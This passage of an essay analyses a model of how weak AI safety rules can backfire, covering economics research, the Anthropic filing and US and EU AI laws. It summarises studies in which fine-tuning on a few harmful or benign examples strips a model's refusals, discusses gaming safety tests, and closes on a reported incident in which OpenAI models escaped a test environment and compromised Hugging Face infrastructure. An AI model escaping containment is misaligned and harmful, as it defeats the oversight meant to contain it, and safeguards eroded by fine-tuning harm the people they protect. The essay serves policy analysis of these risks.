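James Buchanan's "Samaritan's dilemma" (1975) is closer to the AI case. Someone who knows that a kind person will rescue them has less reason to look after themselves, and the kind person can't credibly threaten to refuse. Parents might spend their savings, for example, knowing that their children won't let them starve. A safety floor forces the specialist to act like the kind person whenever it wants to sell the product, even though it isn't motivated by kindness.

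### Minimum quality standards

A larger body of research deals with legal minimums for quality in competitive markets. It begins with Hayne Leland's 1979 paper on markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Good sellers in these markets can't charge more than bad ones, so some good sellers leave, and a minimum standard can help by removing the worst products. Laufer and colleagues instead assume that buyers see how safe a product is and pay accordingly. In Leland's kind of market, firms might do little for safety without a law, so few legal minimums would be weak.

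Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, finds that a standard can improve even products that already meet it. The standard forces the low-quality seller to improve, which narrows the quality gap between the products and intensifies price competition. The high-quality seller then raises its own quality to widen the gap again. Ronnen adds that the case for standards is stronger for safety products, because their use also benefits people who didn't buy them.

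Later papers assumed a different kind of competition and found less favourable results. In Valletti (2000), *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, firms choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge, and a mild standard always lowers total welfare. Pezzino studies three such firms and finds that average quality rises but domestic welfare falls, at least if all the firms are domestic. Welfare can fall while products get safer, so lower welfare does not by itself mean that a standard has backfired.

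*Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?* (Garella, 2004) describes the effect closest to that of a weak floor. It studies standards set below the lowest quality on the market, which every firm already meets. One of two competing firms makes the better product and does research to reduce the cost of improving it. A standard just below the lowest existing quality gives that firm less reason to invest. As in the AI model, the rule has an effect even though everyone already complies, and the effect is largest when the rule is close to current practice. But Garella's firms are rivals, so neither can leave its work for the other to finish.

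The floors in the AI model are set outside the model, so firms can't influence them. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, models a high-quality firm that can commit to a level of quality before the government sets its standard. The government then sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and welfare falls. This suggests that a legislature might end up with a weak floor if firms commit early and it sets the law in response.

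There is also evidence from actual firms, but it concerns standards that are too high. *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations* uses data from a nationally representative sample of markets. Minimum standards made firms more likely to leave some markets, and when high-quality firms left, both the average and the best quality available fell. Laufer and colleagues can't capture this effect because their main model has only one product.

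### Liability and innovation

Laufer and colleagues say they drew inspiration from a 1993 paper by Viscusi and Moore on product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. Viscusi and Moore asked whether liability discourages new products. In their data on American manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs went with more innovation, and very high costs with less. In their theoretical model, a firm chooses both safety and innovation, much as the AI firms choose safety and performance. But the model has only one firm, so the firm can't shift work onto another, and the order of moves has no effect.

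Varian considers liability with two parties. When their efforts add together and each party's cost per unit of effort is constant, the best rule puts the cost of failure on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, and that party should do all the work. In the AI model, costs rise with the square of the work, so it is wasteful for either firm to do everything. A rule that makes only the lowest-cost firm liable therefore suits Varian's model better than the AI model.

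### Risk compensation and working to the standard

People sometimes use "backfiring" to mean what economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt better protected took more risks. By his account, passengers were more likely to survive a crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrians died.

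In Peltzman's account, drivers take more risks because their cars are safer, whereas in the AI model the product itself becomes less safe, whether or not anyone feels protected. A high enough safety floor stops the rules from backfiring in the AI model, but better brakes might encourage still faster driving. Both effects could occur together if doctors checked AI summaries less carefully because the software had passed an inspection, though the model doesn't include users who could respond this way.

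A firm may also do little more than a rule or contract requires. There is some evidence of this among meat suppliers in the United States. The Department of Agriculture buys ground beef for school lunches and rejects any that contains salmonella, which is a stricter condition than the law sets for ordinary sales. *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017) describes a 2014 study in which the department's researchers compared suppliers' test results. Suppliers that sold to schools had salmonella in 0.7% of samples from their school orders and 1.6% of samples from their commercial sales. The rate was 4.1% for suppliers that were approved to sell to schools but chose not to.

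The first two figures are the most useful because they come from the same suppliers. Companies that could deliver beef with a rate of 0.7% delivered beef with more than twice that rate when the buyer was less strict. They may have taken less care, or they may have sold other customers the beef that was unfit for schools. Even the higher rate was well within the legal limit.

Chicken plants offer a better test of whether a standard makes clean producers careless. In 2011 the government reduced the number of carcasses allowed to test positive for salmonella from 12 in 51 to 5 in 51. In *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, Ollinger, Lim and Evans followed 164 plants from 2009 to 2014, sorted into five groups by their earlier results. The three cleanest groups already had rates below half the new limit, so they could have become less careful and still met it, but their rates did not change significantly.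 Only the second-worst group improved measurably, and the statistical evidence for that improvement is weak.

The gap between the worst and best groups narrowed from 13.3 percentage points in 2008–09 to 2.8 in 2012–14. Some of the narrowing may be due to chance, because Ollinger and colleagues ranked the plants by their results from 2007 to 2011, so the worst group probably included plants that had just had a few bad years.

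In the AI model, a firm working alone would not lower its safety to a weak minimum standard, so the meat studies address a different question. Testing whether a standard backfires would require one that applies to the finished food, and records of what suppliers further up the chain did before and after it took effect.

### Other models of AI markets

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu and colleagues find that a law forcing an established AI developer to open its model can reduce investment and leave the market worse off. They consider an established developer that chooses how open to make its model, a company that adapts the model, and a new developer that wants to compete. Openness helps the adapting company, whose use of the model produces data that make later adaptation cheaper, but it also lets the new developer learn from the model. In some conditions the established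 developer does best by limiting openness.

The rule in that case stops the developer from doing something it would prefer to do. A safety floor on the developer alone never backfires in the PNAS model, so the two papers' warnings apply to different laws. A government that required both openness and safety from developers would need to consider each effect separately.

Taitler and Ben-Porat, in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), study a chatbot that competes with an online forum where people answer each other's questions. If the chatbot sometimes declines to answer questions about new topics, more people use the forum, and the company can later train the chatbot on their answers. Both the company and its users can gain in the long run, so a rule that made the chatbot answer everything could hurt the users it was meant to help. Laufer and colleagues note that this paper, like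 theirs, treats regulation as a limit on what a developer may choose.

In *Safety vs. Performance* (2025), Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt examine how concern about safety affects competition between developers. A well-known company risks its reputation if its model is unsafe, so it gives up some performance for safety. A newcomer with less to lose can concentrate on performance and may need far less data to compete. Public pressure that falls mostly on the largest company can therefore help a rival with weaker safeguards win customers. The PNAS model describes a different effect, in which one company's safety work reduces what a partner has to do.

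## The model's assumptions compared with the AI market

In the running example, a safety floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the finished product less safe, by up to a quarter. Those numbers depend on seven premises, several of which are false for the AI market of 2026. Correcting some of these premises shrinks the harmful range, while correcting others widens it or moves it to floors that looked safe. The variants below each extend the safety-only game by changing one premise, and they are not results from the PNAS paper.

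### Safety as a number that each firm adds to

In the model, the specialist can improve on the developer's safety work but never damage it. Researchers have known since 2023 that real fine-tuning can damage it. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, was enough to make it help with malware and hate speech. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened its safeguards, but to a lesser extent.

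Later models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that refused almost every harmful request in a standard test. After training on 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests. In a similar test of scientific knowledge, accuracy fell by only about 10%, so a company that checks only whether its product still works could easily miss the damage. Gentler fine-tuning methods helped at first but protected less as the training data grew.

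Suppose adapting a model destroys half of the safety the developer built into it. Each unit of the developer's work earns half as much, so the developer stops at 0.125, of which only 0.0625 survives. The specialist adds its usual 0.25, which brings the product to 0.3125. Floors between about 0.281 and 0.3125 make the product less safe than having no floor, but the largest fall is 10% instead of 25%. The fall is smaller because the developer contributes little safety that it could withdraw, though the product is also much less safe without a floor.

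The damage can be easy to repair. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and making the model begin its answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the rate of harmful answers. They argue that the model still detects a harmful request after fine-tuning but no longer connects it to a refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper from November, states much the same finding in its title. *GradShield* (2026) describes other defenses, some that change the fine-tuning itself and others that repair the model afterwards.

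If cheap repairs work because of what the AI learned in the developer's training, the specialist's work depends on the developer's and can't fully replace it. The developer would then gain less by leaving safety to the specialist, and weak safety rules would backfire less than they do in the model.

Some dangers are beyond the specialist's control. A medical software company can't stop someone from asking the developer's own chatbot for help with a biological weapon, or prevent thieves from copying the model. If the floor covers only clinical errors, and buyers reward work on these other dangers separately, the developer has no new reason to neglect them. But if the regulator combines all the dangers into one score, the specialist can meet the floor by removing errors from summaries while the developer cuts work that nobody else can do, and the score won't reflect all of the resulting harm.

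The model therefore fits ordinary errors, which both firms can reduce, better than it fits catastrophic risks. Tsoy likewise limits the competing model to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce.

### Charging by use

The firms in the model split the product's revenue, whereas real developers usually charge customers by usage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid by usage. According to Research & Development World, Anthropic and its peers have been moving more work onto metered billing, and some customers have responded by rationing their use. Uber spent a year's AI budget in four months and then capped use at $1,500 per employee per month.

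A usage fee works like a revenue share when a safer product attracts more users, because each new user adds paid queries. But if safety lets the specialist charge more for the same amount of use, the developer gets none of the increase. Suppose half of the revenue added by safety comes from more use and half from higher prices. A developer that receives half of the revenue from more use then gets a quarter of the total increase. It contributes 0.125 to the product's safety and the specialist contributes 0.375. The product still reaches 0.5, but floors backfire only above 0.4375, and they reduce safety by at most 12.5%.

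Usage fees also make backfiring worse, because part of what a specialist spends on making its product safer goes to the developer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes a specialist that uploads its data to the developer's computers, pays for fine-tuning, typically by the amount of data, and pays again each time it uses the resulting model. A company that retrains the model to stop it from omitting allergies, or runs every summary through the model a second time as a check, therefore pays the developer more than one that does neither.

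If a fifth of the specialist's safety spending ends up as profit for the developer, the harmful range starts at about 0.351 instead of 0.375, and safety can fall by 30%. By cutting back on safety, the developer both avoids work and profits from the work it sells. Which of the two effects of usage fees is larger depends on the developer's profit margin and on how buyers respond to safety, neither of which is known from the published figures.

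How a provider charges may affect safety even without a law. In Tsoy's model, the provider spends more on safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each token, a small piece of text.

### Several developers and many customers

Real specialists can choose among a few suppliers, not just one as in the model. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, although the company has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with minimum spending.

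Laufer and colleagues think "healthy competition" between developers could reduce backfiring, and the running example supports them. Under a floor of 0.4, a specialist that receives a model with no safety work earns 0.04. If a rival offered a model with a safety level of 0.25 on the same terms, the specialist would switch and earn 0.1875. The floor increases the specialist's gain from using the safer model, from 0.125 without a floor to 0.1475 with it. A developer that cut its safety work in response to the law would therefore risk losing customers.

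This works only if the specialist can tell which model is safer and is able to switch to it. A company that has fine-tuned one developer's model on that developer's computers may have to repeat the work with another. Developers also compete on performance, which can discourage safety. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe.

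Competition between specialists matters less to whether a weak safety floor backfires than it may seem. Specialists compete in Tsoy's model, and a weak floor on them has no effect there, but competition isn't the reason. Each specialist adds safety data until another item would cost more than it saves. Because every item costs the same, the specialist aims for the same total whatever the provider did, like the second contributor in Varian's model. A floor below that total never forces the specialist to do more, so the provider can't use it to shift work onto the specialist.

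The specialist in the PNAS model has no such target, because its first improvement is always cheap, even on a model that is already very safe. That is plausible if the two firms fix different kinds of problem. If they fix the same kind, the developer will already have dealt with the easy cases, and the specialist's costs should depend on the total level of safety. In the running example, a specialist with costs of that kind would raise any model below 0.25 to that level and stop. The developer would do nothing, with or without a weak floor, and a floor would never backfire. One of the most important things to establish about any real market is therefore whether the two firms do different safety work. This probably varies with the risk, since a developer may do little to prevent errors about drug allergies but a lot to prevent hate speech.

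### Ten markets and one rule

Most large developers sell the same model to many industries, while a law may cover only one of those industries. The following illustration extends the paper's model and is not one of the paper's results. As in the earlier example with three specialists, the developer pays for its own work once.

Ten equal markets share one base model. The developer's cost parameter, c0, is 10 instead of 1, and everything else is as in the running example. Revenue and cost are both ten times as large, so the developer still stops at 0.25 when there is no law. Each specialist adds 0.25, which brings every product to 0.5, and the developer's profit is 1.875.

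Now the law sets a floor for clinical software alone. If the developer cuts back far enough for the floor to determine the safety of the clinical product, its work no longer earns anything in that market. It still earns 0.5 per unit in each of the other nine, or 4.5 in total. The cost of another unit is 20β0, so the developer stops where 20β0 = 4.5, at 0.225. Its profit is then:

0.5θD + 4.5 × 0.475 − 10 × 0.225² = 0.5θD + 1.63125

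This is more than 1.875 once the floor passes 0.4875.

| Floor for clinical software | Developer's level (β0) | Clinical product | Each of the other nine products | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.49 | 0.475 | 0.477 |
| 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.488 |
| 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.543 | 0.589 |

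Backfiring almost disappears in the clinical market. The harmful range there runs only from 0.4875 to 0.5, and the largest fall is 2.5%, because nine other markets still reward the developer for its work. But those nine markets have no floor, and their products become 5% less safe, which an inspector of clinical software would not see.

The other markets also lose safety when the floor is too high to count as weak. A floor of 0.6 makes clinical software safer but lowers the average safety of the ten products. The average recovers only when the floor reaches 0.725. At around 0.89, the clinical specialist can no longer afford to fill the gap, and the developer has to do more safety work to keep it as a customer. With a floor of 1, all ten products are safer than they would be without a law.

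The damage grows with the share of the developer's business that the law covers. If five of the ten markets have the same floor, the developer cuts its work by half, and the harmful range in those markets starts at 0.4375. If all ten have it, the developer can stop that work completely, and the range starts at 0.375, as in the game with one specialist. So a rule for one small industry should have little effect on a large developer, while a rule for every specialist could have the full effect described in the paper.

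### Measuring safety and enforcing the law

Everyone in the model knows exactly how safe each product is, and no product below its minimum safety standard reaches the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with fines large enough to deter any firm from cheating.

Real measurements of AI safety are much less reliable than the model assumes. *GradShield* notes that minor choices about how to run a test can change the results considerably. Arbel (2026) adds in *Catalytic Regulation* that safety test scores tend to rise with an AI system's general abilities, so a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

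Suppose a specialist can make its product look 0.1 safer than it is at no cost, perhaps by training it on questions like the inspector's. A floor of 0.55 then requires true safety of only 0.45. The developer stops work, the specialist brings the product to 0.45, and the inspector records 0.55. Any official floor between 0.475 and 0.6 leaves the product less safe than it would be without a law.

The model's proof that a safety floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire assumes that a product which passes the test is at least as safe as the floor. If firms can game the test, a regulator who sets the floor slightly above current practice as a precaution may still end up in the harmful range.

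Random errors in the test shift the range of harmful floors without changing its width, because a specialist that fears failing an inspection will aim above the floor. If it aims 0.05 above, the harmful floors lie between 0.325 and 0.45 instead of between 0.375 and 0.5.

Patchy enforcement makes backfiring less likely, but it also makes high floors less useful, so it is hardly a remedy.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

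People in the car industry used to say that safety doesn't sell. Arbel recalls that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, let its competitors use it, and went on to build one of the best-known brands in the industry. The two companies had different results selling safety to much the same public, so these examples don't show whether AI buyers will favor safer products.

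The evidence from AI companies is mixed too. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but by Arbel's account the team received only 1% to 2%. That suggests the company expected to gain more from other uses of its computers, though the promise concerned research and not the safety of any particular product. Business customers have obvious reasons to want software that doesn't embarrass them or get them sued, but they may not recognize it. Qian and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily predict how often an AI product will make things up, and give the example of DoNotPay, a company that falsely advertised its product as a robot lawyer able to replace human expertise.

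If buyers notice only half of each improvement in safety, r is effectively 0.5 instead of 1. Without a law, the firms then raise the product's safety to only 0.25, and only floors between 0.1875 and 0.25 are harmful. A floor of 0.4, which backfires in the running example, would instead raise safety by 60%. As in the game with performance, the case against a modest floor on the specialist weakens as buyers reward safety less.

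A law could also change what buyers pay attention to. Instead of comparing error rates or asking other hospitals about a product, a hospital might check only whether the product has passed. If buyers then pay for every approved product as though it only just met the floor, neither firm earns anything by exceeding the floor, so safety falls to that level, however low it is. Even a floor of 0.3, which has no effect in the running example, would reduce safety from 0.5 to 0.3.

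No source shows that buyers of AI would respond like this, but the possibility affects how a regulator should report its results. Publishing each product's score would preserve the reward for doing better than the minimum, which might be lost if the regulator published only whether the product passed.

### Liability, reputation and a company's own policies

The developer in the model does safety work only to increase its revenue or to meet a minimum safety standard. Courts, journalists and its own charter don't influence it. Real developers do face these pressures, but the pressures prevent a weak standard from backfiring only if they reward the developer for its own safety work and not just for the safety of the finished product.

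Suppose a developer is liable for harm and must pay 0.25 for each unit by which the *finished product* falls short of a safety level of 1. Without a floor, the developer reaches 0.375 and the product 0.625, so liability raises safety. But a floor on the specialist also reduces what the developer pays, because the specialist's extra work reduces the harm for which both could be sued. Floors between 0.4375 and 0.625 make the product up to 30% less safe than having no floor, a slightly larger fall than the worst case without liability.

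If the developer instead pays 0.25 for each unit by which the safety of its *own model* falls short of 1, it again brings the model to 0.375 and the product reaches 0.625. Under a weak floor it still cuts back, but only to 0.125, because relying on the specialist doesn't reduce what it owes. Floors between 0.5 and 0.625 make the product less safe, by at most 20%. Its safety never falls below the 0.5 it would reach with neither liability nor a floor.

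Tsoy also considers a provider that is liable for accidents and finds results similar to those of the main model, in which only the downstream firms pay for accidents. Weak rules don't backfire in that model, so the comparison can't show whether provider liability would prevent backfiring.

Reputation probably works like the second kind of liability when the public blames the developer by name, and like the first when it blames AI products in general. Anthropic evidently values its reputation. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks it disclosed to investors before its planned public share sale.

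Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally has the power to elect a majority of its directors.

A developer's promise never to go below a certain level of safety, if kept, has the same effect in the model as a legal floor on the developer. But the promise has to hold when breaking it would be profitable, which is the situation a weak floor creates. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and wants the rest of the industry to act too. Mowshowitz also finds that the founders and employees together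 can overrule the trust. Neither point shows that Anthropic would cut safety work in response to a law on its customers, but together they suggest that good intentions commit a company less firmly than a rule it can't change.

### Harm to people outside the market

If a hospital buys software to summarize notes and the software omits an allergy, the patient suffers. Such harm affects neither firm's payoff unless it costs the hospital money and the hospital then pays less for the software.

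AI developers acknowledge that the harm could extend much further. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

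Adding these people to the model would not change the firms' choices, so the same floors would backfire, but they would do more harm. A floor of 0.4 lowers the two firms' combined profit by 0.135. If each unit of safety also spares other people harm worth as much as the revenue it earns, those people lose another 0.1.

Harm to outsiders also gives a regulator a reason to set the safety floor well above the harmful range rather than set no floor. The model leaves out the possibility that a less safe product sells fewer copies and so exposes fewer people to harm. That could offset some of the damage from a weak floor, but only if buyers notice the drop in safety.

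### Data that could test the mechanism

Researchers could test the mechanism if a government imposed a safety floor on specialists alone, slightly below current practice. The mechanism predicts that specialists would spend more on safety and developers would spend less. Many finished products that had been spread out above the floor would end up exactly at it. If the developers sell the same base models in other industries, products there would also become less safe, even though the law doesn't cover them.

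The ten-market illustration also predicts which developers will cut back most. A developer that earns half its revenue in the regulated industry should reduce its safety work far more than one that earns a tenth of its revenue there. Comparing how the two groups change is better than comparing developers before and after the law, because over the same period new models will come out, prices will fall, and safety techniques will improve for everyone.

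Figures for safety spending would be the most direct evidence, but they are hard to obtain. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, but that total doesn't show how much went to safety. Even a company that wanted to separate safety spending from the rest would struggle, since some work makes a model both safer and more capable. Arbel, who proposes tax credits for safety research, considers this the most serious objection to them and suggests audits to address it. OpenAI reportedly gave its safety team less than it had promised, which is another reason to prefer audited records to announcements.

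Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing the base models themselves. Anyone can buy access to most of them, so an independent group could run the same secret tests on each developer's successive models before specialists adapt them. It would have to compare models of similar ability, because safety scores tend to rise with capability. It should also fine-tune each model on the same harmless data and test it again. Only the second test would reveal whether a developer had saved money by building safeguards that look sound in the original model but don't survive adaptation.

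Contracts between developers and specialists would help explain the results. If developers charge specialists less after cutting their own safety work, the specialists don't bear the whole cost, and developers have less incentive to cut back than in the model. If specialists pay the same rates and buy more computing for their compliance work, developers have more incentive to cut back than in the model. Records of which customers switched developers would show whether competition limits the damage.

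Laboratory experiments could test one part of the argument sooner. Researchers could pair volunteers, as Gächter and colleagues did, pay them according to the model's formulas, and impose a floor of 0.4 on the second player in some games. The experiment would show whether people in the developer's position notice that they can stop work and whether people in the specialist's position accept a profit of 0.04 instead of walking away, though companies might behave differently.

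If developers changed nothing after a real law came into force, it could be because the mechanism does not operate in that market or because the floor was too low to trigger it, like the floor of 0.3 in the running example. Researchers could tell which only if they knew how safe the products were before the law. They would therefore need to start measuring both base models and finished products before legislators announce a floor, since developers may begin to adjust as soon as they expect one.

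## What the result means for AI laws

In the game that Laufer and colleagues analyze, a regulator can set only two numbers. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law, and that policymakers can't use it to choose between liability, audits and taxes. Laufer advises anyone judging a proposal for AI regulation to ask who has to meet the standard and how other companies will respond.

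In the model, a minimum safety level imposed on the specialist backfires only if it is no higher than the level the two firms would have delivered anyway. Applying the result to a law therefore requires knowing whether the law sets a minimum safety level, which many AI laws do not, and how that minimum compares with current practice.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 became law. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media calls all these bills "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue AI systems. The PNAS result applies directly to only a few of them.

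### Positions on whom to bind

People who prefer regulating uses of AI to regulating models often cite the dangers of controlling models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing of models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways". If only a few approved companies may build powerful models, everyone else depends on those companies. A rule about a particular use, such as clinical software, doesn't create that problem because anyone can still build a model.

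But a rule that covers only uses assumes that developers will work as before even though it places no duties on them, and the model gives a reason to doubt that. The model also suggests that a strict rule on uses can enrich the companies that opponents of licensing worry about, at the specialist's expense. It doesn't address Howard's point about power, because its only developer has no rivals to shut out. It also doesn't show that rules on uses fail in general, since a high enough safety floor for the specialist still makes the product safer.

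Others want to regulate the largest developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, defended New York's RAISE Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 as "far better than the average proposed AI bill". Both bills addressed events that could kill many people, and the New York bill at the time covered only companies that spent at least $100 million on training. LawAI accepted many criticisms of the bills but argued that if they fail, the likely result is a worse law or none.

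This position fares best in the model, because a safety floor on the developer alone never backfires. But the developer will leave the market if the floor is too high, which limits how much it can raise safety. That limit matters for errors in clinical summaries, but less for help with biological weapons, where a specialist could do little about the risk in any case.

Laufer favors laws that bind both firms. Sexton (2026) does too, arguing in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that good regulation has to manage risks from both the development and the application of AI. The best argument for binding both is that each firm can do safety work that the other can't, and will do more of it if the law makes the other contribute.

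Rules that bind both developers and specialists can also backfire if both floors are low. A legislature that gave developers a token duty and specialists a modest one would cover the whole supply chain but could still make things worse. Supporters of regulating both therefore need to explain how high each floor should be, and they can't work that out from the model without data on real firms.

A last group would rely on liability or on existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law "must not chase" technology, partly because early statutes invite regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a similar position held by the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants the government to enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself.

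Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees with Senator Josh Hawley that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. But Marcus objects to the growing use of liability as an argument against regulation, as in an interview with Joe Lonsdale that David Sacks promoted online. Marcus thinks liability is pointless without regulation suited to AI. Mark Cuban replied to Sacks that somebody still has to pass new laws or work out how the current ones apply.

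The PNAS result compares a minimum safety standard with no standard, but existing law already covers some uses of AI. Hospitals, employers and lenders have legal duties towards the people they deal with, and when AI is involved those duties fall on the companies closest to the customer. Relying on existing law could therefore amount to something like a rule on specialists alone.

Laufer and colleagues give an example from outside AI. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving firms that delivered parcels for Amazon, and the strict financial and managerial policies that put those firms under pressure. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractor is responsible. Labor regulators have responded to such arrangements with the idea of "joint employment", which makes both companies responsible for protecting workers, much as safety floors on both firms in the model would make both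 responsible for AI safety.

Liability could also produce a weak floor by accident. Courts often judge whether a company took enough care partly by what is usual in its trade. Suppose they held clinical software companies to a standard slightly below usual practice, and no company could stay in business without meeting it. The developer would stop work, usual practice would fall to the standard, and courts would judge the next case against that lower practice. In the running example, safety could fall this way from 0.5 to 0.375, where the developer would resume work. This is an extension of the model, not a finding about any court.

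The paper's other legal comparison fits its model less well. In the 1990s an American court held the internet service Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it employed moderators. Another court had let off CompuServe, which didn't moderate. Congress then passed Section 230, which exempts internet services from this kind of liability, partly because it worried that companies would stop moderating. Laufer and colleagues see this as a case of lawmakers preferring almost no regulation to weak regulation. But nothing in their game punishes a developer for working on safety, as the court punished Prodigy for moderating. The developer does less because somebody else is required to finish the safety work. Removing a legal duty, which could solve Prodigy's problem, is therefore a worse remedy in the game than adding one.

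### What the laws require

The table sorts the main laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026. "Developers" and "specialists" here mean what they do in the model, which is not always what they mean in the statute.

| Law or bill | Status | Whom it mainly binds | Minimum level of safety? | More than firms already did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | Developers | Partly, for the most powerful models | Unclear |
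| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Specialists and their customers | Yes, in general terms | Unclear |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Largest developers | No | Little, for the leading firms |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Largest developers | No | Little, for the leading firms |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Largest developers | No | Yes, outside audits |
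| Colorado SB 26-189 | From January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Makers and users of automated decision tools | No | Varies by firm |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Partly | Varies by firm |
| Three federal proposals | Not law | Developers | Depends on the bill | Probably |

The rule that backfires in the model is a measurable minimum safety standard for specialists, set slightly below what their products already achieve. None of these laws clearly matches it, and the laws on the most powerful models differ from it greatly.

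Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers found that state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the fight over SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed, as taking a "very light-touch approach". According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California chose disclosure over restrictions on what models can do.

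The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company reduces these risks, but the law doesn't specify how much the company must reduce them. According to its preamble, the major developers "have already voluntarily established" such frameworks.

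So the model applies to SB 53 only by analogy. The nearest equivalent is a developer that sets its own floor, since the law also requires companies to comply with what they publish. In the running example, the developer would have no reason to promise more than 0.25, the level it reaches anyway. Even that promise would be useful if the developer couldn't weaken it later, because it would stop the developer from dropping below 0.25 to free ride on a later rule for specialists. But SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

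The frameworks also cover catastrophic harms rather than everyday errors. A company could keep every promise about biological weapons while doing less to stop its model from leaving drug allergies out of summaries. According to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, federal policymakers have concentrated on advanced models, and states more on uses such as employment, healthcare and insurance. Together, these efforts could lead to rules on both firms, but the model finds gains from binding both only if each must meet a minimum standard for the same kind of safety. If the developer has duties only for catastrophes and the specialist only for clinical errors, each kind of safety is still regulated at only one firm.

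New York's law followed a similar path. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025, then negotiated amendments that became law in March 2026. The earlier bill that LawAI defended required "appropriate" safeguards and a published protocol, which might have worked as a loose minimum standard for developers. In the final version, as listed in Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the section on developers' models deals with transparency.

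Illinois went further with SB 315, the first American law to require yearly outside audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report to a state agency and the attorney general. But the auditors check whether companies comply "with their own standards", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer that had promised little could still pass.

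John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. He may well be right, and the backfiring result is not evidence against his view.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to the model because it has separate duties for the two kinds of firm. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and must report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the European AI Office and told the public.

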